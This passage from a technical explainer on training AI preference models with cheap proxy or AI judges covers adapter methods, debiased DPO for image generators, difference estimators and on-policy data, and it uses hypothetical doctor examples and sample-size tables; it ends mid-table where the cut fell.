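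This avoids the problem with pooling the datasets, because only true labels influence the adapter. In the earlier example, 9,000 proxy labels outweighed 1,000 true ones. Here the 9,000 would help the model learn to read prompts and write answers, and it would learn which answer goes with which prompt from the 1,000. Zhu and colleagues accept that training on both datasets at once might be more efficient, but they keep the stages separate so that they can compare the number of true labels needed for the adapter with the number needed to learn the policy from scratch.

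Ordinary language models can refer back to the whole prompt as they write each word. In this architecture, everything the response takes from the prompt has to pass through D numbers, including a patient's allergy, age and current medicines. A small D makes the adapter easy to learn but leaves little room for detail. If a developer let the decoder read the prompt directly, the guarantee would no longer hold.

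### Why the agreement rate can mislead

The conditions don't require the two doctors to agree often. Suppose every patient has a headache, 5% of the headaches come in the morning, and the two possible responses are tests and painkillers. The experienced doctor's reward is 2 for the suitable response (tests for morning headaches and painkillers for the rest) and 0 for the other. If β = 1 and the reference policy chooses each response half the time, the optimal policy gives the suitable response 88% of the time.

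One student has learned the rule backwards and prefers painkillers for morning headaches and tests for the rest. Another thinks stress causes all headaches and always prefers painkillers. Two labels from the experienced doctor on the same comparison match 79% of the time, so neither student could reasonably be expected to match the doctor more often than that.

| Student | Agreement with the experienced doctor | Meets the conditions? |
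|---|---|---|
| Learned the rule backwards | 21% | yes, with D = 1 and L = 1 |
| Blames stress for every headache | 76% | no |

The first student's labels are more useful for training the encoder, even though the second student agrees with the experienced doctor more often. An encoder trained on the first student's labels learns to separate the two kinds of headache, so the adapter only has to swap the answers. A handful of true labels would reveal the swap, since the experienced doctor would choose tests for about nine in ten morning headaches. With the second student's labels, the encoder learns to treat all headaches the same. Once the developer freezes it, the adapter receives the same input for both kinds and can only give the same answer. More true labels can't fix this unless the developer also retrains the encoder.

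Suppose the second student hesitates a little over morning headaches, so that the proxy policy recommends tests to 13% of those patients and 12% of the others. The adapter can now use the difference between the two groups, but it must make that difference much larger. The distance between the student's two distributions is log(13/12), or 0.08, and the distance between the experienced doctor's is log(88/12), or about 2. L is therefore about 25. Any small error the encoder makes in the first stage may also grow 25-fold.

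The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A policy trained only on the second student's labels would match the experienced doctor's for 95% of patients, so those labels are useful, although they fail on the few patients for whom a mistake could be fatal.

Consistent errors don't always satisfy the conditions, either. A judge who always favours long answers is consistent, but image inclusion requires the proxy policy to produce the true policy's short, careful answers for at least some prompts. If the bias lengthens every response, the proxy policy may never produce them. The conditions better suit a judge who knows the right answers but gives them to the wrong patients than one who distorts every answer in the same direction.

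### How many true labels the theorems call for

Zhu and colleagues give one sample size for learning only the adapter, when the developer already knows the encoder, matrix and decoder, and another for learning the whole policy from true labels. The second depends on D′, the number of dimensions in a general-purpose numerical representation of the prompts. They assume D′ is much larger than D.

Both guarantee that, with high probability, the average loss on the labelled comparisons is within ε of the average loss on new ones, for every policy under consideration. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, so ε = 0.1 is a modest standard. With the constants for smoothness set to 1, and without a small term for the chance of failure, the sizes are proportional to

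with proxy labels: (D/ε²) · (96√D/ε)^D · log(96√D/ε)

without proxy labels: (D′/ε²) · (48√D′/ε)^D′ · log(48√D′/ε)

The proof counts how many policies the developer must tell apart. It covers the input space with a grid whose spacing depends on ε and allows a separate choice of output at each grid point. A line needs about 1/ε points, a square 1/ε² and a five-dimensional cube 1/ε⁵, which is why the dimension appears as an exponent. For ε = 0.1 the formulas give the following.

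| Dimension | True labels with proxy labels (D) | True labels without proxy labels (D′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 2.7 billion | 600 million |
| 3 | 10 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

If the prompts have five dimensions and the adapter has one, proxy labels reduce the number of true labels needed from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 660,000, a factor of more than seven trillion. At any given dimension, the route with proxy labels needs more true labels because its proof uses a coarser argument, so all of the benefit comes from the drop in dimension.

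Even the smallest number in the middle column, 660,000 labels, would cost $89 million at the doctors' rate of $135 per usable label. The 3,700 labels in the earlier $500,000 contract would guarantee an ε of only about 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. The smoothness constants increase the number of labels required, because the adapter's constant also goes into the bracket with the exponent D. For the hesitant student, with an L of about 25, the requirement for D = 1 would rise from 660,000 to more than 16 million.

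### How much the comparison proves

The paper writes both sample sizes with the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower limit, but the proofs show only that this many labels are enough. The sizes are therefore upper limits on the number needed, and comparing them can't establish that proxy labels help, because a developer without proxy labels might also succeed with far fewer than 5 × 10¹⁸ true labels. A proof that they help would have to show that every method without proxy labels needs more true labels than the adapter does.

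Such a proof may be possible in the worst case. If we assume only that a function is Lipschitz, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the dimension, a standard result in statistics. Real preferences probably have much more structure. If the reward were a weighted sum of five features, the earlier formula √(d/n) would give an error in the reward of 0.1 after about 500 labels. That formula measures a different error, but the two figures are so far apart that the assumption clearly matters more than the choice of judge.

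The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the first stage is exact. Zhu and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation when the proxy dataset is much larger than the true one. But the first stage has to learn the student's policy from prompts with D′ dimensions, which is the same kind of problem as learning the experienced doctor's policy from scratch. By the same reasoning, it could take about 5 × 10¹⁸ proxy labels, which would cost $50 quadrillion at a cent each. If the method is to work at all, the formula must greatly overestimate the labels needed for this stage, in which case it probably also overestimates the labels needed to learn without proxies.

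A developer can check the conditions, though this is harder than checking an agreement rate. The developer could train a policy on the proxy labels, find 200 pairs of patients whom it treats almost identically, and ask the experienced doctor to choose between the same two responses for both patients in each pair. If the doctor wants the same treatment for both, with a reward difference of 2, the two choices will differ about 21% of the time. If the doctor wants opposite treatments for a tenth of the pairs, the rate rises to about 27%. With 200 pairs the standard error is three percentage points, so the difference is about two standard errors, barely enough for the test to detect. The test would require 400 true labels, or $54,000 at the earlier price, and would still miss a rare condition that the student never recognises.

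Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to guide label collection, and this advice does not depend on the exact sample sizes. A hospital looking for cheaper judges should prefer people who notice the same details as its experienced doctors, even if their conclusions are often wrong. It could also ask these judges to label pairs of patients who differ in a single important detail.

### A simulated judge with a temperature of five

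The 2024 paper contains no experiments, but the conference slides add a small simulated problem. Each prompt is five numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and there are three possible responses. The true policy reduces the five numbers to one and uses that number to set the probabilities of the responses, so D = 1 and D′ = 5, as in the comparison above. Zhu and colleagues get the proxy policy by dividing the true policy's log-probabilities by a temperature T = 5, which makes the probabilities more even.

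Dividing by five never changes the order of the responses. If the reference policy gives all three the same probability, the proxy reward is a fifth of the true one. When two responses differ by 2 in true reward, the proxy judge picks the better one about 60% of the time, and the true judge picks it 88% of the time. The proxy judge is therefore more like the careless judge described earlier than the student doctor, who prescribes the wrong treatment. The adapter only has to multiply the log-odds by five. A developer who knew the temperature could get the same result without any true labels by dividing β by five.

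The example also shows how strict image inclusion is. The log-odds between any two responses are always five times as large under the true policy as under the proxy. If the prompts keep the proxy's log-odds between −1 and 1, the true policy's range from −5 to 5, and the proxy never gives the true policy's most confident answers. If the log-odds have no limit, the two policies can have the same set of answers, but then a bounded set V can't encode them under the log-probability distance. Read literally, the conditions exclude every proxy of this kind, including a student doctor who shares all of the experienced doctor's views but holds them less firmly. A decoder with a suitable form could still extrapolate to more confident answers, so the method may work where the theorem doesn't apply.

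### Imperfect reward models and a steady supply of true labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use proxies differently, to help decide which responses to show the true judge rather than to define the goal. The developer collects true labels throughout training (online RLHF) and also has several imperfect reward models of unknown quality to use as proxies. These might come from the same task in another language, a language model acting as judge, or a simple rule, such as how closely a summary resembles an expert's. An existing policy can also serve, because DPO's formula converts any policy into a reward.

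The choice of responses matters because a judge can't reveal that a response is excellent if nobody ever shows it. Huang and colleagues measure how well a policy π covers the optimal policy π† with

coverage = average of π†(y|x) / π(y|x), over responses y from π†

The coverage is 1 if the two policies are identical and grows if π rarely writes responses that π† favours, so lower is better. In an earlier result that the paper builds on, the shortfall remaining after n true labels is at most proportional to coverage/√n when the labelled responses come from π. Doubling the coverage therefore quadruples the labels required for the same guarantee.

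A developer can't calculate the coverage directly without knowing π†. Huang and colleagues' main insight is that the KL penalty makes it possible to judge coverage by a policy's value, meaning its average true reward minus the penalty. The derivation is short. Let t be the ratio π†(y|x)/π(y|x) and take averages over responses from π. Then

coverage − 1 = average of (t − 1)²

and the policy's shortfall in value, divided by β, is KL(π ‖ π†), which equals

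average of (t − 1 − log t)

Both quantities are zero when t is always 1. The first can be larger than the second by at most the factor κ(t) = (t − 1)²/(t − 1 − log t), evaluated at the largest possible t. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, no sensible policy can differ from the reference policy by a factor of more than e^(R/β), so t is at most e^(2R/β). Therefore

coverage ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · shortfall / β

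The KL penalty ensures that a policy with a high value covers the optimal policy well. Without the penalty, if one response earns R and another earns R − 0.001, a policy that always produces the second is nearly optimal, but the judge never sees the best response, so the policy's coverage coefficient is infinite.

The headache example shows how different this criterion is from Zhu and colleagues' conditions.

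| Policy that writes the responses | Shortfall in value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the experienced doctor | 0 | 1.0 |
| Trained on the student who blames stress | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| Reference policy | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Trained on the student with the rule backwards | 1.52 | 6.5 |

Huang and colleagues' rule favours the student who blames stress, whose labels the two-stage method can't correct. If the number of true labels required grows with the square of the coverage, using responses from that student's policy instead of the reference policy would cut the number by about a third. Responses from the backwards student's policy would require about 17 times as many labels as the reference policy. The value of a proxy therefore depends on how the developer plans to use it, since the backwards student's labels suit an adapter almost perfectly but are a poor guide to which responses to try.

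The stress student's error also does less lasting harm here, because the experienced doctor keeps supplying labels and the imperfect reward only affects what the doctor sees. The policy still recommends tests to about 12% of patients with morning headaches, so the doctor has chances to show that recommending tests is the better response. Progress on those patients may be slow, because they make up 5% of the prompts and only about 185 of 3,700 true labels would concern them.

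### The regret bound and the summarisation tests

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization, estimates the value of each candidate policy and generates responses with the most promising one. It works without advance information about which reward models are good. The candidates include a policy trained on all the true labels collected so far, an approach they call self-transfer. As the labels accumulate, this policy should perform better than those based on imperfect rewards, and the algorithm then stops relying on the proxies.

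The measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall in value over all T rounds of training. Regret is low in the early rounds if at least one imperfect reward is good. Later it grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round falls as 1/√T. Earlier methods have the same dependence on T, but their bounds also include a factor for how complicated the set of possible policies is. Self-transfer removes most of that factor, whether or not the imperfect rewards are good.

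This bound also has large constants. The guarantee for self-transfer includes the average shortfall so far multiplied by κ, which is e^(2R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million. If the average shortfall starts near 1 and falls as 1/√T, that term stays important for more than 10¹⁹ rounds. As with Zhu and colleagues' sample sizes, the formula shows what makes the problem easier, but a hospital can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The bound also gets much worse as β shrinks, because the argument depends on the KL penalty to rule out extreme policies.

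For practical use, Huang and colleagues replace the estimated values with win rates. They compare responses from each candidate policy with responses from the policy in training, and borrow from a candidate that wins often. Win rates are much easier to estimate, and a low one suggests that the candidate covers the optimal policy poorly. The method can be added to DPO and similar algorithms. They tested it by training T5 models, an older family of language models from Google, to summarise text, and report that it was effective. Cheap judges already do well on summarisation, an everyday task, so the tests are weak evidence about medicine, where a proxy might miss a critical symptom.

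The online method also requires the experienced doctor to label new responses during training, which is hard to arrange when vendors need weeks of notice. Zhu and colleagues' method can use a fixed set of true labels that the doctor finished months ago. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study a related problem in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, where part of the data is a fixed set of preferences that may be biased and may come from a less competent rater. A debiased loss, which uses a few true labels to estimate and subtract the proxy's errors, also works with fixed data and doesn't require the two doctors to sort patients in the same way.

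## Image preferences with one human label in four

In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a debiased loss on image generators, using 1,250 comparisons labelled by people and 3,750 by an AI judge. They report results close to those from 5,000 human labels.

### One pool of image pairs and two judges

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. The exact probability of a picture is impractical to compute, so DPO for these models uses a substitute. It adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how much more accurately the trained model removes the noise than the reference model does. The difference between the two images gives a score

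s = β · (improvement on image 1 − improvement on image 0)

and σ(s) serves as the policy's probability that image 1 wins.

The comparisons came from two public collections, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. For Pick-a-Pic, visitors to a website wrote prompts and chose between two generated images. For HPDv2, annotators ranked images that different models had made from the same prompt. Pham and colleagues used an automatic quality score to select 5,000 comparisons from each collection. They kept the human labels on a random quarter and had Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, label the rest.

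The split is random, so both judges label prompts and image pairs from the same distribution, as in the formal model. The images come from several models rather than a single reference policy, and the "true judge" of Pick-a-Pic is a crowd of visitors with different tastes. Both complications affect the two parts of the pool equally, so the judge is still the only systematic difference between them.

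Qwen agreed with the human label on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs. When it disagreed, it tended to choose images with a coherent subject and a consistent style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism.

### Subtracting the AI judge's errors

Let N be the number of pairs in the pool and n the number with human labels. The human label z is 1 if image 1 won and 0 if image 0 won. The AI judge's label ẑ can be 0, 1 or a probability in between. The DPO loss on one pair is

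ℓ(s, z) = log(1 + e^s) − z · s

which is the earlier −log σ loss, rewritten so that the label says which image won. The debiased loss is

average of ℓ(s, ẑ) over all N pairs + average of [ℓ(s, z) − ℓ(s, ẑ)] over the n human-labelled pairs

The first average is the training loss over all pairs, computed with the AI judge's labels. The second is taken over the pairs with both labels and measures how much the loss changes when a person's label replaces the AI judge's.

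The human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the pool, so for any fixed policy the average of ℓ(s, ẑ) has the same expected value over those pairs as over the whole pool. The two averages cancel in expectation and leave the average of ℓ(s, z), which is the loss a developer would get by having people label everything. This holds however inaccurate the AI judge is, even if its labels are like those of the student doctor who blames stress for every headache, which the adapter could not correct. It does require a random sample, so a developer who chooses which pairs people label, or whose two datasets contain different images, has to reweight the data first.

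Ordinary mixing lacks this protection. For comparison, Pham and colleagues used a version that adds the average loss on the human-labelled pairs to the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs. Human labels therefore carry half the weight, although they cover only a quarter of the pairs. If people always choose one side for a type of image and the AI judge always chooses the other, a policy trained on this mixture learns to treat the two as equally good.

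### A training label of −2.7

The loss is linear in the label, so the averages in the debiased loss collapse into one ordinary DPO loss with a new target for each pair:

pair without a human label: target = ẑ

pair with a human label: target = ẑ + (N/n) · (z − ẑ)

Suppose the AI judge gives image 1 a 0.9 probability of being better, and the person picks image 0. With 5,000 pairs and 1,250 human labels, N/n is 4, and the target is

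0.9 + 4 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7

The target of −2.7 is outside the range of labels a judge could give because it also corrects for pairs that nobody checked. If three similar pairs keep the AI judge's 0.9, the four targets add up to 2.7 − 2.7 = 0, so their average equals the human label of 0. If the person had agreed with the AI judge, the target would have been 1.3 and the four targets would have averaged 1.

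Such targets make training harder. With a label of 0, the slope of the loss is σ(s), which approaches 0 as the policy learns to reject image 1. With a target of −2.7, the slope is σ(s) + 2.7, which stays above 2.7, so a network that memorises this pair can lower its loss without limit. This may be why Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, found training unstable when they minimised the same kind of loss directly. They instead multiplied the correction by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training.

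Pham and colleagues instead filled half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs. Each of those pairs then appears three times as often as an AI-labelled one, and the correction factor drops from 4 to 2. The target in the example becomes −0.9, and the expected loss stays the same.

### The difference estimator

Survey statisticians have corrected cheap predictions in this way since the 1970s. Suppose an AI model has marked 5,000 essays with an average of 7.0, and a teacher marks a random sample and finds the AI's marks half a point too high on average. The corrected estimate is 6.5. With F for the cheap prediction and Y for the true value, the formula is

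estimate = average of F over all N + average of (Y − F) over the n checked cases

This is the difference estimator, which Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a framework that combines many machine predictions with a few true labels to produce confidence intervals that are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the framework's estimator for an average is identical to the one from 1976. The debiased loss applies the same formula to a training loss.

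Both literatures also have a weighted version:

estimate = average of Y over the n + λ · (average of F over all N − average of F over the n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction above, and λ = 0 ignores the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data. Survey statisticians call the same formula the generalised regression estimator. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used a closely related estimator to combine automatic scores with human judgements of text. It found that how much this reduces the number of human labels needed depends on the correlation between the scores and the judgements.

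### What an AI label is worth

An estimate can be right on average and still be too noisy to use. Suppose people prefer image 1 half the time, and a developer wants to estimate that rate. The AI judge's errors are equally likely in either direction, and its labels are unlimited, so the developer knows the average of its labels exactly.

Each human label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4 and the average of n human labels has a variance of 1/(4n). Under full correction, the remaining uncertainty comes from Y − F, which is 0 when the judges agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree. If a is the agreement rate, the variance of that difference is 1 − a. Full correction is better than human labels alone only if 1 − a is below 1/4, so the judges must agree more than 75% of the time.

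The weighted version has a lower variance, (1 − ρ²)/(4n), where ρ = 2a − 1 is the correlation between the judges and also the best weight here. One human label then counts as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels.

| Agreement rate | One human label counts as, full correction | One human label counts as, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 63% | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 83% | 1.47 | 1.77 |
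| 93% | 3.57 | 3.84 |

At Qwen's 83% agreement on Pick-a-Pic, the best weight makes each human label count as about 1.8 labels. At 63%, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators, each counts as 1.07. In the earlier contract for 3,700 doctors' labels at $135 each, an AI judge with 83% agreement would give the same precision for about $218,000 less, and one with 63% agreement would save about $34,000. A judge that agrees only 21% of the time, like the student who learned the headache rule backwards, is as useful as one that agrees 79% of the time, because the best weight becomes negative.

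Measured savings in human preference labels are mostly modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. An off-the-shelf AI judge reduced the human labels needed by at most 12.2%, and one trained further on human labels reduced them by up to 24.8%. These reductions are equivalent to having at most 14% and 33% more human labels. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) combined a raw AI judge with a few human ratings, which raised the effective number of human labels by 2% on one task and cut it by 40% on another.

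*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using an AI judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. In the balanced example, these limits correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the new model being tested can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

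A developer also has to estimate the best weight from the same scarce human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that errors in this estimate can outweigh the benefit of the AI labels. With n human labels and normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), so a judge whose labels are unrelated to people's never helps. A judge with a correlation of 0.26, the figure for 63% agreement, meets this condition once there are 17 human labels.

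### Why training need not follow the table

Training a policy means estimating many quantities at once. Each training step follows the gradient, the average direction in which changing the network would lower the loss, and a judge can be informative about some parts of the gradient and useless for others. Qwen might be right about nearly every malformed hand but wrong about most choices between a photograph and an illustration, and its overall agreement rate would not show the difference. Mani and colleagues note that their results also apply to the average gradient, but that how the gradient affects the trained parameters is hard to describe exactly with a limited number of labels.

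The theory can be even less favourable than the table. Suppose an AI judge reports the exact probability that people will prefer image 1, and a policy can reproduce those probabilities. Once the policy does so, the AI judge's labels no longer change it. The correction still does, because the 1,250 individual human choices differ from their probabilities by chance, and this noise is the same as in training on the human labels alone. With a large enough sample, even this ideal judge would add no precision. The theorem of Zhu, Ding and colleagues is consistent with this, since its bound shrinks as the number of human labels grows, and the AI labels count fully only if they always match the human ones.

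With limited data, AI labels can still help by exposing the network to many more prompts and images before it gets close to the best policy. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

### Scores from reward models

Pham and colleagues trained two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, in four ways. The table gives the average PickScore on 1,632 test prompts. PickScore is a reward model for images, trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users.

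| Comparisons and generator | 1,250 human labels | Ordinary mixture | Debiased loss | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, the debiased loss beat the mixture by 0.20 and 0.22 points, far more than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was at most 0.017. It also matched training on 5,000 human labels. On HPDv2, the gains over the mixture were only 0.02 and 0.03, probably because Qwen made fewer errors there, which left less for the correction to remove.

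The score probably matched the all-human score because PickScore changes little with extra human labels in these experiments, rather than because 3,750 AI labels were as useful as 3,750 human ones. By the formula for averages, 1,250 human labels in a pool of 5,000 with 83% agreement are equivalent to only about 1,640 under full correction. With SD1.5 on HPDv2, quadrupling the human labels left the score at 21.61. In another test on SD1.5, Pham and colleagues used the debiased loss with equal numbers of human and AI labels and got 21.85, slightly less than the 21.91 they got on Pick-a-Pic with a quarter human labels.

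The methods differed more on a second measure. Pham and colleagues used ImageReward, a different reward model, to score each method's image for every prompt, and counted how often each method's image scored highest. For SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, the human-only model came first on 16.0% of prompts, the mixture on 19.4%, the debiased loss on 22.4% and all-human training on 26.9%. The debiased loss closed 39% of the gap between the mixture and all-human training for SD1.5, and 91% for SDXL.

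Methods built for random label errors did worse than the debiased loss, as expected when the AI judge's errors follow a pattern. The closest competitor, a related correction that Xu and colleagues designed for language models, scored 21.85 on PickScore but took more than twice as long to train because it generates new images during training.

### Blind comparisons by people

About 20 people also compared around 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. The table shows how often the first method won, leaving out ties, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

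| Question | Debiased loss against mixture | All-human against debiased loss | All-human against mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7–60.8) | 53.7% (49.4–57.8) | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |
| General preference | 54.1% (50.4–57.7) | 54.0% (50.1–57.9) | 56.3% (51.5–60.9) |
| Prompt following | 53.4% (49.0–57.8) | 51.0% (44.3–57.5) | 58.6% (53.0–63.7) |

Raters preferred the debiased model to the mixture for visual quality and, by a small margin, overall. They also preferred the model trained only on human labels to the debiased model overall, by almost the same margin. For prompt following, raters judged about half of the comparisons between the debiased model and the mixture to be ties, and the other votes show no clear preference. The intervals are calculated as if every vote were independent, but only about 20 people voted, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

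The human test did not include the model trained only on the 1,250 human labels. It therefore supports correcting the AI labels if a developer uses them, but the only evidence on whether adding AI labels improved the images comes from the automatic scores.

### Weak judges and larger pools

Pham and colleagues tested how much the AI judge's quality matters by replacing Qwen with weaker judges on Pick-a-Pic. The weakest was CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, and it agreed with people only 50% of the time. The debiased model trained with CLIP's labels still scored close to the one trained with Qwen's. This result is unexpected given the table for averages, where full correction at 50% agreement halves the value of a human label. One possible reason is that CLIP's choices depend on what the images show, so a network can learn where they are wrong.

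Purely random errors gave a result more in line with the table. When random flips left the AI labels right only half the time, the debiased loss scored 21.65 and the mixture 21.56, both below the 21.76 from the human labels alone. The correction reduced the damage from these labels, but discarding them would have been better.

The correction was least useful when the image generator supplied the extra labels itself. This self-training scored 21.79 without the correction and 21.84 with it, although the labels agreed with people's 95% of the time by the end. A model that has already learned from the human labels tends to repeat them on those pairs, so its measured error there is close to zero even if it makes many mistakes elsewhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues saw the gain reverse in a similar situation, with a system that detects objects around a self-driving car. With one-sixteenth of the human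 labels, the debiased loss scored 12.3 on a standard accuracy measure and ordinary mixing scored 11.6, but with a quarter of the labels, mixing scored higher, at 28.4 to 27.5.

Pham and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With 100 to 1,250 human labels in a pool of 5,000, the debiased loss beat the mixture every time, and its lead grew with the number of human labels. They then fixed the human labels at 1,250 and added more AI-labelled pairs. The mixture peaked at 8,800 AI labels and declined after that. The debiased model improved slightly up to 38,800 and was worse at 98,800, though it declined by less than the mixture.

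The AI judge explains only part of the decline in the larger pools. Pham and colleagues added pairs in order of PickScore, so each extension added lower-quality pairs, and results from training on human labels alone also got worse as the pool grew towards 100,000.

### Data filtered by PickScore

PickScore both selected the 5,000 comparisons and graded the results, which could favour a method that suits PickScore's scoring. Pham and colleagues reply that PickScore never supplied a label, that all the methods used the same comparisons and that the test prompts were new. They also repeated the experiment on 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic, with SD1.5 and PixArt-Σ, a generator with a different design.

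| Measure and generator | 1,250 human labels | Ordinary mixture | Debiased loss | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, SD1.5 | 21.67 | 21.69 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| PickScore, PixArt-Σ | 22.34 | 22.57 | 22.58 | 22.67 |
| First place on ImageReward, SD1.5 | 19.1% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 29.1% |
| First place on ImageReward, PixArt-Σ | 19.0% | 22.2% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

The debiased loss still scored higher than the mixture, so filtering did not create the whole effect. But its lead on PickScore fell from 0.20 to 0.06 for SD1.5 and shrank to 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. On ImageReward, which was not used for filtering, the lead was still clear for both generators.

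Filtering removed many ambiguous pairs, so it may also have made the AI judge look more accurate than it would on ordinary data. *MJ1* (2026) reports that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were right on 70–76% of the comparisons in Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of judges that work with images, and that the best open models reached about 64%. Newer models may do better, but at those rates full correction, which Pham and colleagues used throughout, would be roughly neutral or harmful for estimating an average, and a developer would want to give the AI labels a smaller weight.

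### The constant in the convergence rate

The paper's main theorem bounds the squared error of the learned preference scores by a constant divided by N, the size of the whole pool, however poor the AI judge is. This appears stronger than the result in the table for averages, and a quick reading could suggest that 3,750 AI labels are as good as 3,750 human ones.

The constant, however, depends on the share of pairs with human labels. The proof has to allow for targets as extreme as the correction factor N/n can make them, and the square of that factor enters the bound:

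squared error ≤ constant × (N/n)² / N = constant × N/n²

With 1,250 human labels in a pool of 5,000, this bound is four times the corresponding bound for the human labels alone. If the pool grows to 100,000 with no more human labels, the bound grows by another factor of 20. A larger upper bound does not prove that extra AI labels do harm, and a sharper proof might remove some of this growth. But the theorem gives no reason to expect AI labels to replace human ones, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the debiased loss is always at least as good as human labels alone when data are limited.

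## Text preferences when the two datasets contain different responses

In the image experiments, a random draw decided which pairs people labelled, so both judges saw the same kinds of images. A developer working with text often has two datasets that different teams collected for different purposes. The human labels may come from a public collection, with other people's questions and answers from models that are several years old. The AI labels may be on pairs that the developer's own model wrote last week. In the notation of the formal model, the two processes are now

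true process: G† = (r†, π_H, p_H)

proxy process: G̃ = (r̃, π_A, p_A)

Here π_H and π_A are the models that wrote the responses, and p_H and p_A are the distributions of prompts. All three ingredients can differ between the two datasets.

A mismatch in responses does harm even when the judge is perfect. Suppose the old model wrote B (longer and less careful) and C (useless) from the earlier example, but never A (short and careful). The true judge's labels then compare only B with C, so DPO can learn how much more likely B should be than C, but nothing about A, the best response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a general theorem that a DPO training step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the comparisons never include it. The theorem assumes that training on one response doesn't affect others. In a real network, it also affects similar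 responses, so training on short, careful answers to other prompts might still make A more likely.

The same problem occurs with prompts. A model learns little about morning headaches from a dataset with no prompts about them, whoever labels it. If the right prompts and responses are present but in the wrong proportions, a model will still learn the true reward from enough true labels. With a limited number of labels, the reward estimates are worst for the pairs that are rarest in the dataset, which may be the ones the current model produces most often.

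### Changing the responses and keeping the judge

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice …?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made almost the reverse of the formal model's comparison. They kept the prompts and the judge fixed and changed only the responses. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and used PairRM, a model that ranks responses, to label UltraFeedback's existing responses in one dataset and responses from the model in training in the other. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers.

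| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback's responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from on-policy data, which uses the model's own responses, as from data with other models' responses. Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy data as from other models' responses, and on-policy data made Phi-2 slightly worse. After a first round on UltraFeedback's responses, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses and only 3.0 from a second round on UltraFeedback's.

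Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from varied responses early in preference training and from high-quality ones later. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training, whereas this version of Zephyr had only been trained to imitate example answers. Another explanation is that a weak model writes few good responses for the judge to choose from. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better winning responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the losing ones made little difference. Some of UltraFeedback's responses came from GPT-4, so many of its winners were probably better than anything Zephyr could write.

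*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found a clearer advantage for on-policy data. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. Training it on responses from another model, aya-3B, improved it by at most 1.7 points and often left it unchanged or slightly worse. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is the smaller model, and EuroLLM may have had little to learn from its responses.

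Lambert writes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented" and cites *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the RewardBench test. The paper reports training the same Tülu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

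| Reward model built from | Comparisons used to train it | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
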